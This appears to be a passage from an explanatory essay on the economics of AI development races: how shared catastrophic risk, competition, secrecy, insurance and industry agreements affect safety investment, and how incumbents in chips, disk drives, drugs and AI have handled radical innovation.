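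## What changes when an accident would harm everyone?

In the earlier examples, a company that caused an accident lost 300 or 50, and its rivals lost nothing. A large enough AI accident, such as a system escaping its developer's control, could put every AI company out of business and injure people who never used the product. A careful firm would suffer along with the careless one, which removes much of the reward for being careful.

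### Who counts the loss?

Suppose three firms each expect future profits of 100. One of them could speed up its research and take 5 in profit from each of the others, but this would add a 5% chance of a disaster that ends all three businesses and does 2,000 of harm to the public. Its own expected profit would still rise, to 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, so it speeds up. Its rivals' combined expected profits fall from 200 to 180.5, and the public's expected loss is 100. Economists call these losses to others an externality, and a firm that cares only about profit ignores them.

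The other two firms have the same reason to speed up. If all three do, none gains customers, the chance of disaster is about 14%, and each firm's expected payoff is about 86 instead of 100. A firm that held back while the others sped up would expect even less, about 81, because it would lose customers and still be harmed if a rival caused a disaster.

A shared disaster also makes incumbents less cautious relative to entrants. In the earlier example, the incumbent's old product is worth 100, and a new product worth 160 would drive it out. If the new product has a 0.2 probability of ending both firms' businesses, either firm can expect 128 from owning it. With no rival, the incumbent can expect to gain only 28. But if the entrant is certain to succeed when the incumbent doesn't, the incumbent has no old profit left to protect, so both firms have 128 at stake. When an accident hurt only the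 firm that caused it, the incumbent had 100 at stake and the entrant had 150.

### How rivalry cuts into safety

Most economic work on this problem starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety means slower progress. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, the team with the highest score wins, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the teams' enmity, or how much each minds losing to a rival. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

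Suppose a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, the leader is 0.3 more capable than the runner-up, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would have to cut its own to 0.3 to match the leader's score. Winning with a safety level of 0.3 would be worth 0.3 to the runner-up, the same as it gets from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6). The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as 0.6 without giving the runner-up a reason to compete, but this still leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, the highest such level would be 0.2.

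According to *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, information about rivals can too, because a team that knows a competitor is close behind also knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies the idea to firms with limited resources. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and the risk rises.

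When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race to build AGI even though its expected value is negative. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it safely, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever builds it. A lone firm would expect 60 − 80 = −20 and would not build it. If a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −80, while one that enters and wins half the time expects 30 − 80 = −50. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well try to win. But a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so a loss as large as 200 makes sense only if the people deciding also count the harm they would suffer personally.

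This result depends on a very large reward for being first. Fradkin finds that popular applications use several language models at once, which suggests that today's reward is smaller, though AGI might be different. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research.

### When does danger stop a race?

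In the example with three firms, a firm whose rivals hold back will race only if racing adds less than about a 9% chance of disaster. Above that, the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain. But if its rivals are already racing, holding back would cut its profits from 100 to 90, so it will accept an added risk of up to 10%. Between 9% and 10%, the three firms might all race or all hold back, depending on what each expects the others to do.

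Two theoretical papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh explore this kind of restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. While either firm is still advancing, disaster arrives at a rate λ(x), which stays the same or rises as the more advanced firm's technology level, x, increases. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

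A firm keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profit from advancing exceeds the risk of disaster. If another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 20% if its rival stood still, and the risk of disaster is 5%, both firms continue. If the gain later falls to 10% a year and the risk rises to 10%, both will have stopped by then. Neither needs to fear stopping first, because the other would see it stop and have no reason to continue alone.

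Competition can still take the technology further than a monopolist would. Each firm expects to gain partly by taking the other's customers, but much of that gain disappears when both advance. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm will stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and no later than a firm that always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. In several versions of the model these limits are close together, so competition adds little danger. But the upper limit holds only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and they trust each other to act rationally.

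Real companies can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' maximum. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it is a distance D above, disaster arrives at the rate:

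λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D)

Here λ₀ is the risk just above the threshold, and φ(D) is the extra risk from going further above it, which never falls as D rises. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed. If α is 50% a year, β is 30%, and g is 0.6, profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 12% when both keep pace with safety. Racing therefore adds 8 percentage points of growth a year, so if the risk above the threshold is a constant 6% a year, both firms race and no equilibrium keeps them at the safe pace permanently.

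At a constant risk above 20% a year, the firms will not always race. By slowing from full speed to the safe pace, the leading firm would give up 0.4 × 50% = 20 points of growth a year but avoid a larger risk, so it would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 8% and 20%, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria. In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. If the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an "effective" risk, which is similar to an average.

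Even in this model, the leader keeps racing despite high danger if safety is far enough behind, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying in danger the whole time. Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival draw level, which a real company's investors might not accept.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion because a firm in their model can't escape the danger by being the only one to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can lower the danger by slowing down if it is in the lead or if its rival would slow down too. So even a large danger makes a firm slow down only when doing so would make that firm safer.

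*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) considers governments instead of firms. Standard investment theory predicts delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. To explain this, Tan models a race in which the potential loss exceeds the money invested and is linked to the speed of development. Governments have military and political reasons to race, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a company would do for profit alone.

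### Why secret progress makes restraint harder

A company can appear to keep a safe pace while secretly racing ahead with unreleased models. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models this by assuming that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, so a firm that races in secret gains a lead before its rival can respond. In the example above, if the risk is 9% a year, firms will keep a safe pace only if secret progress becomes visible within about eight months. At 12%, they will do so even with a delay of almost three years. Below 8%, even a very short delay is too long, while above 20% firms will keep a safe pace however long the delay.

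These calculations assume that a model creates risk only after its release, but Anthropic's security-testing incidents suggest that developing one in secret may also be dangerous.

In *Racing to Ruin*, if a firm would take too long to notice that its rival had stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster detection, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that suspects its rival might never stop under any circumstances. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

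Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about rivals can increase the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so they mainly use the information to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond, a careful firm can use the same information to check that its rival is also being careful. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the main patterns in their volunteers' choices with a few simple strategies that depended on the rival's behaviour. If AI companies behave similarly, transparency should help when they can respond quickly, but it may hurt in a short race for a single decisive lead.

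### How much faster would competing firms go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the effect of competition. In the model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research on more capable AI. Another 5% goes to safety and the rest to customers. The companies pass through a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger of catastrophe per month is:

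λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the AI's capability, and speed is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system that capable, and k(F) × speed is the danger of building a more capable one. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and companies that finish the takeoff period earlier are more likely to win it.

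Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce total hazard before a company will accept it. If the three companies chose a common pace to maximise their joint profit, the answer would be 0.25% a month, the rate at which they discount future income. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, which raises the figure to 0.75%. Delay would also hurt its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5%. Competing companies therefore refuse delays that would benefit them all. For N companies with discount rate r, the general formula is:

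Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

| Situation in Gan's example | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, limited to 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies act separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
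| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it does not establish that competition is that strong.

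The 69-month figure also depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months however slowly the companies go, so after 69 months 0.06% of it would be more than all they had at the start. The model leaves out the revenue from customers that would help pay for this growth. Even the common rule counts only the companies' own losses, so a rule that also counted harm to the public might be stricter.

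Gan's results depend heavily on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, a much smaller gain than in the main example. If the chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would make companies spend half their computing power on research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, although they were not asked about a full-speed takeoff.

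In the main version of Gan's model, each company puts more of its computing power into capability research as competitors join, from 11% with two companies to 50% with three and the maximum of 95% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms bring more danger, but the firms in their model divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas each of Gan's companies has its own. If each new company adds its own hazard, Gan finds that the share going to research can fall as companies join, though total risk still rises in every case tested, from one company to five. The argument for stopping in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more than two firms, provided every firm can see the others stop. Adding competitors may therefore do the most harm when companies cannot observe and respond to each other.

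The models also differ on whether one company's restraint will spread. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can make a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's example, if one company cuts its research to the level that a rule for all three would set, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the rule would produce. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to one company's slight slowdown by speeding up.

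Gan finds that companies would stop racing if they all published their findings immediately. They would then all have the same capability, so no company could improve its chance of winning the prize by working faster. Each company's research would also speed up everyone's progress and increase everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each company would therefore face the same choice as the industry as a whole, and would slow to the pace the industry would choose.

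Even a short delay in publishing would bring back part of the race. In Gan's example, a four-month head start would raise a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 40%. Four months is about the average lag Epoch AI found for open models in early 2026. Companies could also keep some research private. Gan's hazard covers only AI that acts against its developers' intentions, so the result does not account for the danger of giving powerful methods to people who would misuse them.

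### What AI companies have said and signed

Several AI executives have said they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so," as *Racing to Ruin* recounts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

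The next month, Anthropic weakened its promise to slow down alone. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes some sense in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, where a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down but a follower cannot. But a company that found its promise too expensive would have made the same change. The permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin* is also unrealistic, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise to pause, as Anthropic did.

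In September, Amodei published an essay urging companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing capability research so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

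Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls may be partly self-interested, since common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Firms also give up very little by supporting a rule that does not yet exist. But if the danger is in the middle range, where firms will either all race or all hold back, even such support might help by changing what firms expect of each other.

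On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of research.

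Gan therefore expects the accord to leave the race about as fast as before. If each company in the model used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which would cancel part of the benefit. With the same safety work and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

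Audits might help more in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where companies need to know promptly what their rivals are doing. An auditor could make a safe pace easier to sustain by reporting how far each company's unreleased AI systems had advanced. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it may not provide this information.

### Would a slower race protect incumbents?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. If a rule delays a new product for everyone, the incumbent profits from its old product for longer, while an entrant with nothing to sell still has to pay its staff.

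Gan's common rule would preserve existing differences in size because it gives every company the same research share. A company with ten times the computing power could still put ten times as much into research. This problem does not arise in the model, where all companies have equal computing power. The rule would also reduce the computing power used for capability research, leaving more for paying customers. That would make incumbents more willing to accept a common rule, but would also give them a selfish reason to ask for one.

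Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve safety in some circumstances, and consolidation would be even better for incumbents. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed might also encourage private firms to be more careful, without leaving the field entirely to established companies.

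Agreements between competitors also raise antitrust questions. The companies that signed the accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan distinguishes agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

A rule that protects incumbents' profits can still reduce the danger, so whether it is a good idea depends more on its details than on the companies' motives. A limit on only the largest training runs would mainly restrict incumbents, while expensive audits for every company would burden entrants more. A badly written rule could also slow research on a new paradigm that might be easier to control.

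### Could customers or insurers make firms more careful?

Business customers have their own reasons to pay for safer AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice. The agency's own reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model or train one further itself.

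The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own training before they compete for customers. Accidents do less harm as training data grows, but with diminishing returns. If the harm is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, for instance, halving the harm takes four times as much data.

Competition makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its safety work. A legal minimum would raise safety investment, but Tsoy warns that a strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

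Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency that buys a safer chatbot avoids embarrassing mistakes but is still just as exposed to a disaster caused by an AI company it has never dealt with. Customers therefore have little reason to pay for protection against a shared catastrophe, even if they fear one.

Insurance could reduce the carelessness that limited liability allows. The start-up in the earlier example had a 0.2 probability of doing 300 of damage but expected to lose only 10. If the law required it to insure the full amount, a fair premium would be 60. An insurer might reward proper testing with a lower premium.

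Insurance works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 in capital covers a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 100,000 of damage. The expected damage is 1,000, but limited liability protects the insurer just as it protected the start-up. The insurer can lose only its capital, so it could profitably charge little more than 10. Selling policies to more AI companies would not spread the risk, since one disaster could bring claims against all of them. Governments could promise to pay the rest, but unless they charged for that promise, AI companies would still have too little reason to prevent the disaster.

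## What have incumbents in other industries done?

An incumbent can miss a new technology because it doesn't want to replace its own product, or because it pursues the technology but does the work badly. These failures look similar from outside. Some of the best attempts to tell them apart come from studies of chip-making machines, hard disk drives and medicines.

### Investing without success in photolithography

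*Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) compares two explanations for why entrants replace incumbents. It uses a detailed field study of companies that made photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The economic explanation, which goes back to Arrow and Reinganum, is that incumbents have less to gain from radical innovation. The organisational explanation is that they suffer from inertia and get less out of the research they do.

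The two explanations are hard to separate when an innovation both drives out the old product (radical in an economic sense) and makes a firm's know-how obsolete (radical in an organisational sense), because both then predict that entrants will win. According to a summary of *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation* on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers, all the innovations in Henderson's data were incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organisational sense. Incumbents therefore had a good financial reason to pursue them.

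Established firms invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit innovations that made their know-how obsolete, their research was significantly less productive than entrants' research.

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) had already suggested why, based on a two-year study of the same industry. In nearly every case, the established firm invested heavily in the next generation of equipment but had very little success. Its engineers relied on what the previous generation had taught them about how a machine's parts work together. A new aligner could use familiar parts in a different arrangement, so engineers who understood every part could still misjudge how the machine would work. Such knowledge also shapes how a company organizes its teams and what those teams tell each other, which makes it hard to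 notice when the knowledge is out of date.

Poor research productivity can be mistaken for a weak incentive to invest. In the earlier example where the old product survives and entry is certain, the incumbent has 110 at stake. A project that costs 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of working brings an expected gain of 11, so the incumbent invests. If its habits cut that chance to one in twenty, the expected gain falls to 5.5 and the incumbent does not invest. An economist who saw only the spending might blame the replacement effect. This mistake could happen in practice, since Wu, Wan and Levinthal quote Henderson as finding that incumbents "appear to have rationally anticipated less productive research efforts" when they invested.

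Henderson's results provide little evidence of how an incumbent treats an innovation that would eliminate its existing profit, because none of the aligners was that radical. But they do show that a large research budget is poor evidence that an incumbent will succeed with a new approach.

### Three motives in the disk drive industry

Between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, the hard disk drive industry moved through five disk sizes, from 14 inches across down to 2.5. In a draft of *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, Igami (2013) counted 178 manufacturers over 23 years. Among the major firms, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and they did so about two years after the entrants. The others gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives shrank.

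The published version, Igami (2017), measures how much of this difference came from displaced profit, from pre-emption (adopting early to deter rivals), and from the cost of adopting the new drive. It covers the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Igami chose these two sizes because both were used in desktop computers and competed directly.

He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes. This shows how much business a new drive would take from an old one. He then inferred what each drive cost to make, and used that to calculate what a firm would earn against any given number of competitors. Finally, he looked for the adoption costs that best explained why firms entered, left, stayed with the old drive or added the new one when they did. If few firms adopted a drive that looked very profitable, for example, adopting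 it must have been expensive.

Igami used these estimates to simulate the industry's history with each motive removed in turn. To remove the concern about displaced profit, he split each incumbent into two independent companies, one making old drives and the other free to make new ones. To remove pre-emption, he had incumbents assume that potential entrants would not respond to their decisions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), a survey of this kind of research, reports the results of both simulations. The result for adoption costs comes from the draft, where Igami set the same cost for incumbents and entrants.

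| What the simulation removes | What happens to incumbents | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about displaced profit | The gap between them and entrants shrinks by 57% | Published |
| Pre-emption | 38% fewer adopt the new drive in the long run | Published |
| Their lower cost of adoption | At most two make the new drive at any time, compared with about five | Draft |

The other two motives made incumbents adopt more readily, so they do not explain the remaining 43% of the gap. Displaced profit held incumbents back by enough to outweigh both. Part of the remaining gap may arise because an incumbent can wait and still have a business, while a potential entrant in the draft's model must enter immediately or give up.

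Waiting was risky, though. In the draft, an incumbent's estimated chance of adopting the new drive rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. About a dozen firms were already making the drive by then, so another would have earned too little to justify the cost. An incumbent that waits for others to prove a new product may therefore find that copying it is no longer profitable.

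Incumbents' cost advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The draft put the cost of adoption at 1.99 for an incumbent and 4.60 for an entrant, but the entrant's figure included the cost of setting up in the industry. An entrant could recover 4.00 if it later left, so only 0.60 was unrecoverable. Igami notes that entrants may therefore have been better at innovation itself, which would fit Henderson's findings.

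Technical risk was also low. Manufacturers shared a roadmap of future disk sizes, and Igami studied when they brought a known product to market rather than whether they could invent it. His model assumes that every firm correctly foresaw demand, so it rules out that some incumbents failed to anticipate it.

### Christensen and the best customers

The best-known account of the disk drive industry is Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He chose the industry because its product generations pass quickly. He argued that good firms often fail because they listen to their best customers, who want better versions of what they already buy. A new product that is worse by those customers' standards, but smaller or cheaper, appeals to other buyers.

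Makers of 8-inch drives, for instance, sold to minicomputer manufacturers, who wanted more storage. The first 5.25-inch drives held less but fitted into desktop computers. An 8-inch manufacturer that asked its customers about the smaller drive would have heard that they had no use for it. The new product then improves until the incumbents' customers want it too, and by then the entrants have years of experience making it.

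*The Other Disruption* (Harvard Business Review, 2016) distinguishes this problem, which starts with customers, from what it calls supply-side disruption, as in photolithography. Firms had to put the new photolithography machines together differently, so a company could know exactly what its customers wanted and still be unable to build it.

Christensen's account also differs from the replacement effect in that it concerns a firm's attention rather than its profit. In his account, an incumbent may have a great deal to gain from the new product and not see it. A strong new rival should push an incumbent that is only protecting old sales to move faster, but it may have no effect on an inattentive incumbent until that incumbent's customers start to leave.

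The difference affects what a firm should do. Christensen recommended giving the new product to a separate organisation with its own customers. This should help with attention, since the new team no longer has to persuade managers who serve the old market. But if the parent company owns all of the new organisation, the new product's success still destroys the parent's old profit. In the earlier example with no rival, the parent would still gain only 60 from a product worth 160. Igami's simulation removed the replacement effect only because the two halves of each incumbent had no common owner. An AI incumbent that buys a minority stake in a new laboratory falls between full ownership and no common ownership.

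Igami also chose the transition in which Christensen's mechanism probably mattered least, since old and new drives had the same buyers. If a new product first sells to different customers, it initially displaces less of the incumbent's profit, but the incumbent is more likely to overlook it. The 57% figure therefore isn't a reliable guide to other changes of disk size, let alone to other industries.

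Critics have questioned how far Christensen's theory applies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers seldom tested it and that his first research was mainly on disk drives. The paper surveyed experts on 77 of Christensen's own examples and found that only seven had all four features it lists as essential to the theory. One of these features was that the incumbent could have responded successfully.

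Christensen's choice of cases is a serious problem. Nearly all successful companies listen to their best customers, so a researcher who studies only leading companies that later failed will find this habit in almost every one, even if it does no harm. Showing that the habit causes failure would also require counting the companies that listened to their customers and survived. His mechanism is still plausible, but his cases don't show how often it causes leading companies to fail.

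### Large firms and exploratory patents

For a broader comparison, Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, combined US Census Bureau data on firms with patent records. They separated internal innovation, which improves a firm's own products, from external innovation, which moves the firm into products it does not yet make. A patent that mostly cites the firm's own earlier patents is probably internal.

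They found that internal innovation grows somewhat faster with firm size than external innovation. Large firms still explore, but exploration is a smaller share of their work. A raw count of self-citations would exaggerate this pattern, because a firm with thousands of patents has more of its own work to cite. Size also differs from incumbency, since a large company may have no product to protect in the market it wants to enter, while a small one may depend entirely on a single old product. The result supports the idea that established companies lean towards improving existing products, but it doesn't show that they do so for fear of displacing their own profits.

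### Novel drugs and acquired drugs

Drug companies make choices closer to the long shots in portfolio theory. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022) measured a drug candidate's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of earlier drugs. Novel candidates were less likely to win US regulatory approval, but they came from patents that appeared more valuable.

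In 2006 Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, began to cover prescription drugs. This brought more cash to companies that already sold drugs to older patients and had years of market protection left. The study found that these companies responded by developing more novel compounds, rather than more near-copies of existing drugs.

An incumbent's old product can therefore help pay for exploration, even if it also gives the firm less to gain from a new one. The result is a little surprising, because a company that could borrow easily and cared only about average profit would already have funded the good novel drugs. Krieger and colleagues interpret it as a sign that companies avoid risk when outside funding is expensive, and that a windfall makes a failed project easier to bear.

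Companies may also drop new drugs to protect their profits from old ones. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tracked drug projects after other companies bought them. Buyers were less likely to continue a project that overlapped with their existing drugs, especially if they faced little competition or their patents were far from expiring. By a conservative estimate, buyers made 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample to stop a future competitor.

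The earlier numbers show why a firm might do this. Suppose an entrant has a drug that will certainly work but needs another 80 of spending. The drug would earn 160 and drive out the incumbent's product, so finishing it is worth 80 to the entrant. If the incumbent bought the project, then before counting the purchase price it would have 80 if it finished the drug and its old profit of 100 if it dropped it. It could pay the entrant 90, abandon the project, and still be better off than if the entrant succeeded.

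This is unusually direct evidence for the replacement effect because it compares what happened to projects whose owners had different amounts to lose. Poor management of acquired projects is a less convincing explanation, since it wouldn't obviously depend on how long the buyer's patents had left. But most acquisitions in the sample were not of this kind, and some entrants might never have started their research without the hope of selling it.

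### Was the danger ever the reason?

None of these studies isolates the effect of hazard, though Kapoor and Klueter (2015) included gene therapy, which was dangerous as well as uncertain. Gene therapy treats disease by altering a patient's genes, and a volunteer died in a trial in 1999. The study examined why established drug companies that had invested in research on radical technologies were reluctant to develop them further.

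They emphasised the business model. A gene therapy usually has to be customised and is given once, or at least much less often than an ordinary drug. That makes it hard to set a price and get insurers to pay. This explanation may well be right, but it doesn't establish how much the fear of another death contributed. The study is more useful as evidence that incumbents may pay for research on a new technology and then hesitate to develop it, even when it doesn't obviously threaten their existing sales.

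Approval statistics also don't show whether a drug failed because it harmed people or because it didn't work. The regulator keeps many dangerous drugs off the market, so the company bears much of the loss as wasted research. AI has no equivalent agency to stop a company from releasing a hazardous system.

### Would AI incumbents behave the same way?

Henderson's findings seem the most likely to apply to AI firms, because they do not depend on a firm being old or very profitable. Recurrent depth resembles an architectural innovation, since it uses familiar layers in a new way. Engineers who understand those layers could still misjudge how to train or monitor the whole system. A world model for robots would make more of a language-model company's knowledge obsolete, and the company would probably notice this sooner.

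AI companies may adapt more easily than aligner makers did, because they rebuild their main products every few months and can hire researchers who know a different approach. But frequent rebuilding may not change the habits of a company that has worked mainly on language models.

The disk drive results are harder to apply to AI. The incumbents Igami studied knew what the next product would be, while nobody knows which AI paradigm will replace the current one, if any does. When each alternative is unlikely to work, an incumbent has less reason to pre-empt rivals on any particular one. But in Igami's study the incentive to pre-empt was strongest just before the market grew, and investors in AI companies expect a lot of growth.

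If the reported operating losses are right, Anthropic and OpenAI also have less profit to displace than their revenue suggests. But those losses include research spending, so a product can bring in much more than it costs to run even while the company loses money, and the replacement effect depends on what the product brings in. Large sums of money also may not fund exploration at AI companies as Krieger and colleagues found they did at drug companies. Medicare's expansion gave drug companies cash they could spend freely, whereas AI companies have already promised much of their future money to suppliers of computing power.

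The evidence on competition between firms of similar size is less clear than one might expect. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon of Intel and AMD, the two main makers of processors for personal computers. In the study's simulations, if Intel had been a monopolist, the best processor's rate of improvement would have risen from 59.9% to 62.4%. But prices would have been 70% higher, and consumers would have been worse off overall.

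The reason is that people keep their computers for years, so a monopolist that doesn't release a better processor will soon have few buyers. The result would reverse if most buyers were new to the market. AI companies sell subscriptions and usage, so customers keep paying even if the model hasn't changed. Many of their customers are also new. A dominant AI company would therefore be under less pressure to replace its own product than Intel was, unless it had strong rivals.

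Once an industry has several firms, more rivals may not increase innovation much. Igami and Uetake (2016) studied the disk drive industry as mergers reduced it from about a dozen firms to three. They found that the relationship between competition and innovation plateaus, which suggests that going from one firm to a few matters more than going from a few to many. A study of car makers in the same survey found that adding another firm would lower the rate of innovation. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on the details of each industry, so applying them to a new one is risky.

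Buying a competitor's project to shut it down may also work less well in AI than in medicine. A drug patent can keep others from making the same compound, so whoever buys the project controls it. In AI, another company can often copy a promising approach, and the people who developed it can leave and start again. If a second start-up were certain to finish the product, the incumbent in the example would lose its old profit of 100 even after buying and dropping the first project, so it would do better to finish that project itself. An AI incumbent that buys a laboratory is therefore more likely to want its people or technology, although it could still abandon the most unusual work because nobody in the larger company knows what to do with it.

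## What have large AI firms explored, and what have they left to new ones?

Google did much of the research behind modern chatbots but let another company release one first. Its researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and in 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model made for conversation. OpenAI, which then had very little revenue, released ChatGPT, also based on the transformer, on 30 November 2022. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot might displace search.

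### Google before ChatGPT

Google let a few outsiders try LaMDA. O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, describes a workshop where writers tested a writing assistant based on it. Some found it useful for quick research, but it wrote dull sentences full of clichés, and the novelist Robin Sloan soon decided it was of little use to him.

In early November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people producing material in bulk with no controls. He said it would not be responsible for Google to lead the way in that.

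Google's staff then asked at a company meeting whether the company had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which drew on a CNBC report. Gizmodo adds that they feared a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products, a problem that small start-ups did not have.

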